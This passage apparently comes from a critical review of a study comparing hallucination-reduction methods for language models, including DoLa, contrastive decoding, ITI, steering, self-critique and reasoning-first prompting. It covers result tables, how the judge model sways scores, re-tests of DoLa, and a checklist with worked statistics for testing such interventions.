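| Top-p 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 61% |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding, weight 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% |
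| ITI, best of three strengths | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| TRACE-LD, a learned adapter | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| HiddenSteer, a learned adapter | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| LoRA, a learned adapter | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Self-critique | 75% | 83% | 71% |

DoLa, contrastive decoding and ITI all scored one to three points below greedy decoding on the combined measure. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 scored two points above it. Only self-critique, in which the model criticises its first answer and then rewrites it, did clearly better.

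Sun then ran three of the methods on all 817 questions. In the next table, a win is a question where only the method's answer was both truthful and informative, and a loss is a question where only the greedy answer was.

| Method | Both | Change, with 95% interval | Wins and losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.1% | – | – | – |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1% | +1.0 (−1.6 to +3.5) | 61 and 53 | .49 |
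| TRACE-LD | 59.1% | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) | 72 and 88 | .23 |
| Self-critique | 64.1% | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) | 68 and 43 | .02 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. The adapter gained one point on 100 questions but lost two points on the full test, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

TRACE-LD is a network with 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the logits at each step. A gate was meant to limit it to risky tokens, but the gate was almost fully open nearly all the time. TRACE-LD changed 15.3% of the tokens, and about half of the changes were to function words such as "the". It made changes throughout the text instead of correcting particular facts. Sun trained 43 versions with different settings, and their combined scores all fell within a four-point range, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain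 its results.

### More caution in contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding gave by far the most truthful answers in the comparison, but many of them contained no useful information. Sun tested how this changed with the weight of the contrast. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Weight | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful but uninformative | False |
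|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 66% | 69% | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 76% | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 42% | 40% | 53% | 7% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2.0 cut false answers from 16% to 7%, but also cut answers that were both truthful and informative from 66% to 40%. Above 0.5, the share of false answers stopped falling and the model only gave more evasive answers.

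Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious, not more accurate. That is fair for high weights but too harsh for lower ones. At a weight of 0.5, contrastive decoding gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred than greedy decoding and only two fewer right ones. A score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does, would rise from 25 to 50, slightly above the 46 for self-critique. This could be a real improvement for a medical service.

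The combined score at a weight of 0.1 is also seven points higher than greedy decoding's, which conflicts with the paper's claim that no earlier method beat a temperature of 0.3. A difference of seven questions in a hundred could be due to chance, and the two results may come from different questions. However, the main comparison uses the best settings for DoLa and ITI but not the best weight for contrastive decoding.

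These numbers don't show whether the questions the model avoids under the contrast are the ones it would otherwise get wrong. An instruction to answer only when confident might remove as many false answers without the extra computation.

### How the judge changes the result

Sun had judge models grade the same answers from greedy decoding and the TRACE-LD adapter in three ways.

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Effect of the adapter |
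|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt with a grading guide | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 70% | 49% | −21 |

The Qwen judge rated the greedy answers 11 points higher than Llama with its default prompt did, and the adapter's answers 11 points lower, so it was not simply stricter. This may be because the adapter's scattered changes made sentences awkward and the judges grade awkward but true sentences differently. Without human grades, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

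The scores in the first row match those in the main comparison, so the main results seem to come from one judge with one prompt. That judge belongs to the same model family as the model under test, even though Sun cites evidence that language models favour their own writing. The paper gives the second judge's grades only for greedy decoding and the adapter, so the gain from self-critique might be smaller or larger under another judge.

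Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Sun reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding gave truthful and informative answers to 76.1% of TruthfulQA's questions, but Ryu and colleagues reported 39.7% for the same model, test and decoding method. Differences in judging and prompting probably account for most of that gap, which is larger than almost every gain from an intervention.

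Judges may also do worse on weak models' answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested detectors on answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model rated a hallucination as more likely to be false than a correct answer only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reasoning first and self-critique

Asking the model to reason before it answers requires no access to logits or activations. The table shows how this method, self-critique, and the adapter each differ from greedy decoding, in percentage points.

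| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reasoning first | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reasoning first | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

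Reasoning before answering helped in five of six cases. It made no difference for Qwen on TruthfulQA, where the model already scored 76.1%. With Llama, the adapter lost almost six points on HaluEval, even though its training examples came from that benchmark.

Longer answers do not explain Llama's gain on TruthfulQA. When told to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, the model scored 75.0%, compared with 61.0% for greedy decoding, with answers less than half as long. Explaining an answer after giving it lowered the score by 1.5 points, so the order of explanation and answer seems to matter. Rewriting an answer without criticising it first worked as well as the full self-critique.

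The 12-point gain seems to come from 200 questions, not all 817. Self-critique produced 25 more good answers on 200 questions, a gain of 12.5 points, but on the full test its wins also exceeded its losses by only 25. If the 200 questions were part of the full test and the conditions were the same, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. The gain from reasoning first could shrink on the full test too.

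HaluEval is also weak evidence, since Sun describes it as a test of detecting hallucinations, not avoiding them. The TriviaQA gains are more relevant to factual errors because TriviaQA requires recall. However, an answer that includes its reasoning has more chances to mention the reference answer, and the paper's check with short answers covers only TruthfulQA.

Ryu and colleagues found smaller benefits from revision when they tested Self-Refine, a similar method, on three instruction-tuned models. It raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 1.2 to 2.2 points but took about seven times as long per token as greedy decoding. On TriviaQA, the overlap with the reference answers fell by more than seven points for two of the three models. The claim that self-critique consistently improves on greedy decoding therefore seems too strong.

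### Weak points in the study

Sun, the paper's only author, had to reimplement DoLa and ITI because the official code does not support Llama 3. A mistake in the new code could make a technique look ineffective. Sun tested ITI at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while the original experiments used 15. If the scale is the same, Sun never tested ITI at its usual strength.

The samples for the older techniques were also small. The paper gives 4.8 points as the smallest effect it could detect 80% of the time, but reports the sample size for this figure as 817 questions in one place and 200 in another; the figure fits 817. With 100 questions, the smallest detectable effect would be roughly 10 to 12 points if answers differed about as often as they did on the full test. The experiment would probably miss a five-point improvement from DoLa. The results for DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding are therefore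 evidence against large gains, but not against small ones.

The results on contamination are hard to reconcile. Sun trained the adapter on some of TruthfulQA's own questions to measure how much this would inflate its score. The text gives a gain of 7.5 points from training on 27.2% of the questions, but a table gives a loss of 1.5 points at 27%. The paper claims that contamination can inflate gains sixfold, yet scores in the table fall as more test questions enter the training data. This discrepancy affects the paper's headline comparison, in which a gain of 7.5 points becomes a loss of 2.0 under strict controls, but not its finding that the adapter fails on the full test.

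Sun lists the base version of Llama 3 8B among the five models but gives no results for it in the tables. The most useful comparison would have been to test DoLa and ITI on both the base and instruction-tuned versions with the same questions and judge, which would have shown whether instruction tuning removes their benefit.

### Re-tests of DoLa

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on DoLa. It tested the method on ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, apparently all base models, and found that part of the original gain came from a calculation error.

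DoLa scores a token by comparing its probabilities in two layers. The original study added up these scores over each answer as if they were log-probabilities, without first applying a softmax. A token that is equally probable in both layers scores 0, which as a log-probability would mean that the token was certain. Adding such scores can favour or penalise an answer for its length. The table shows some of the multiple-choice results, without and with DoLa.

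| Model | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original calculation | 26% → 32% | 41% → 64% |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 40% → 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 56% → 56% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

The correction halved the MC2 gain for LLaMA 7B. Of the other nine models, only Pythia gained much, even though Da Silva and colleagues used the test itself to choose the best DoLa settings for each model, which should favour DoLa. On the FACTOR test, LLaMA 7B gained five points and no other model gained more than one.

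They suggest this is because DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually over the layers. But in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so earlier layers contained little information about which answer was right.

DoLa did not help OLMo, even though OLMo started at 25% on MC1, about as low as the original LLaMA. A low starting score is therefore not enough for DoLa to work. This weakens Sun's suggested explanation for the results on instruction-tuned models, which is that training on human preferences has already captured most of the gains that changing the output probabilities could bring.

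Ryu and colleagues ran DoLa on instruction-tuned models in September 2026, as a rival to their own technique. FreshQA includes questions about recent events.

| Model | TruthfulQA, combined | FreshQA | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% → 39.3% | 30.0% → 16.8% | 47.1% → 47.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% → 43.0% | 26.3% → 26.0% | 47.0% → 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7% → 34.3% | 24.3% → 21.8% | 40.7% → 28.6% |

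Researchers have little incentive to tune a rival technique well, but greedy decoding beat DoLa in seven of these nine comparisons without any tuning. Three newer techniques that also use differences between layers changed the combined TruthfulQA score by −1.9 to +2.4 points. Plain beam search, which does not assess whether a statement is true, raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

Papers on new variants of DoLa continue to report improvements. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns to choose the earlier layer and reports an MC2 of 62.8% for LLaMA-7B. On the two largest models tested, LLaMA-33B and 65B, its method beat DoLa on MC2 but not on MC1, which means that true answers received more probability than with DoLa but did not rank first more often. These results come from 2023 models, so they are not evidence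 that the variant would help a current chatbot.

### Why steering studies report larger gains

The steering results are much more favourable. COBRAS raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined score by 25 points over all 817 questions, about ten times the standard error and far too much to be chance. Sun did not test COBRAS, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Both tested ITI, which gained about ten points in the COBRAS comparison but lost three on Sun's 100 questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

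The models' starting scores probably explain part of this. When Dalili and colleagues steered base models, ITI barely improved Qwen2.5, which already scored 65%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 59%. In the original ITI experiments, two early instruction-tuned models gained more than 20 points each, but they started lower, at 33% and 52%.

Dalili and colleagues fitted each method on one half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other, so the steering could still pick up the style of the reference answers and the expectation that a question contains a myth. The truthfulness intervention brought no real gain on Natural Questions or TriviaQA, which supports the idea that it did.

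The sampling temperature and the choice of judges could also affect the results. The steered models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a method might gain a little by making the output less random. Two small models fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers acted as judges, and no second pair checked their grades.

Some evidence suggests that steering does more than make models evasive or lead them to imitate the benchmark's style. Skifstad and colleagues report that their method improved Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while more than 96% of its answers remained informative. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) fitted a classifier and steering directions on TruthfulQA and applied them to Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model. The model's multiple-choice scores rose on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but that format does not require it to recall the answer itself.

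Average gains can also hide many inputs on which steering backfires. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite. This is a good reason to publish how many inputs improved and how many got worse, as well as the average.

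The largest models in these tests have 70 to 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Reasoning models probably have less to gain from a prompt that asks them to reason first. Sun found that self-critique helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama most, by 13 points, but that reasoning first helped less when a model already scored well. Either trend may not continue in larger models. The study also did not measure toxicity, so it provides no equally strict test of detoxification.

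### How to test an intervention

Sun ends with a seven-point checklist. A sound test would include most of it and add some further safeguards:

1. **Separate the fitting data.** Choose the direction, layer and strength on questions from another source, and use the test questions only once, at the end.
2. **Pair the questions.** Give the original model and the modified one the same questions, and record wins and losses.
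3. **Include free alternatives.** Compare the intervention with greedy decoding, several temperatures and a plain instruction to be accurate. Add a control that contains no information about truth, such as a random direction.
4. **Equalise abstention.** Let the original model decline the questions it is least confident about until both versions abstain equally often. Then count right and wrong answers.
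5. **Equalise length.** Ask both versions for answers of the same length, and check that they comply.
6. **Use two judges.** Take them from different model families, try two grading prompts, and have people grade a sample.
7. **Report uncertainty.** Give a confidence interval, repeat the test with several random seeds, and state how many methods and settings were tried.

Research on models that describe images shows why the third step matters. *Contrastive* methods, which compare predictions from, for example, a clear picture and a distorted one, had seemed to reduce mentions of objects that are not present. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports that with greedy decoding these methods mostly pushed answers towards "yes", which helps only if the model said "no" too often, and that changes unrelated to hallucination produced similar gains. According to *Rethinking the Effectiveness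 of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), free-form answers improved because unlikely tokens were excluded, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and not because of the contrast.

The fourth step lets the original model decline as many questions as the modified model does, which is a stricter test than leaving out refusals. If an intervention makes a model decline 20 questions out of 100, accuracy on the other 80 may rise only because they are easier. Letting the original model also decline 20 shows whether the intervention is better at choosing which questions to skip.

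The self-critique result on TruthfulQA shows how the paired comparison works. Self-critique had 68 wins and 43 losses, and the two versions had the same grade on the remaining 706 questions. The gain is

(68 − 43) / 817 = 3.1 percentage points

If self-critique had no effect, each of the 111 questions with different grades would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. We would then expect about 55.5 wins, with a standard deviation of √111 / 2, or 5.3. The actual number is 2.4 standard deviations higher, and a gap of that size in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The standard error of the gain is

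√(68 + 43 − 25² / 817) / 817 = 1.3 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.5 to 5.6 points. If the researcher had used two separate sets of 817 questions and got the same scores, the standard error would have been 2.4 points and the gain could easily have been due to chance. Pairing reduces the standard error because it removes variation in question difficulty.

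This result is still fragile. Sun compared three methods with greedy decoding on the full test. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.7%, and self-critique just misses it. The calculation also assumes that the grades are right. If 25 of the wins, about 3% of the rewritten answers, were wrong answers that the judge accepted, the true gain would be zero.
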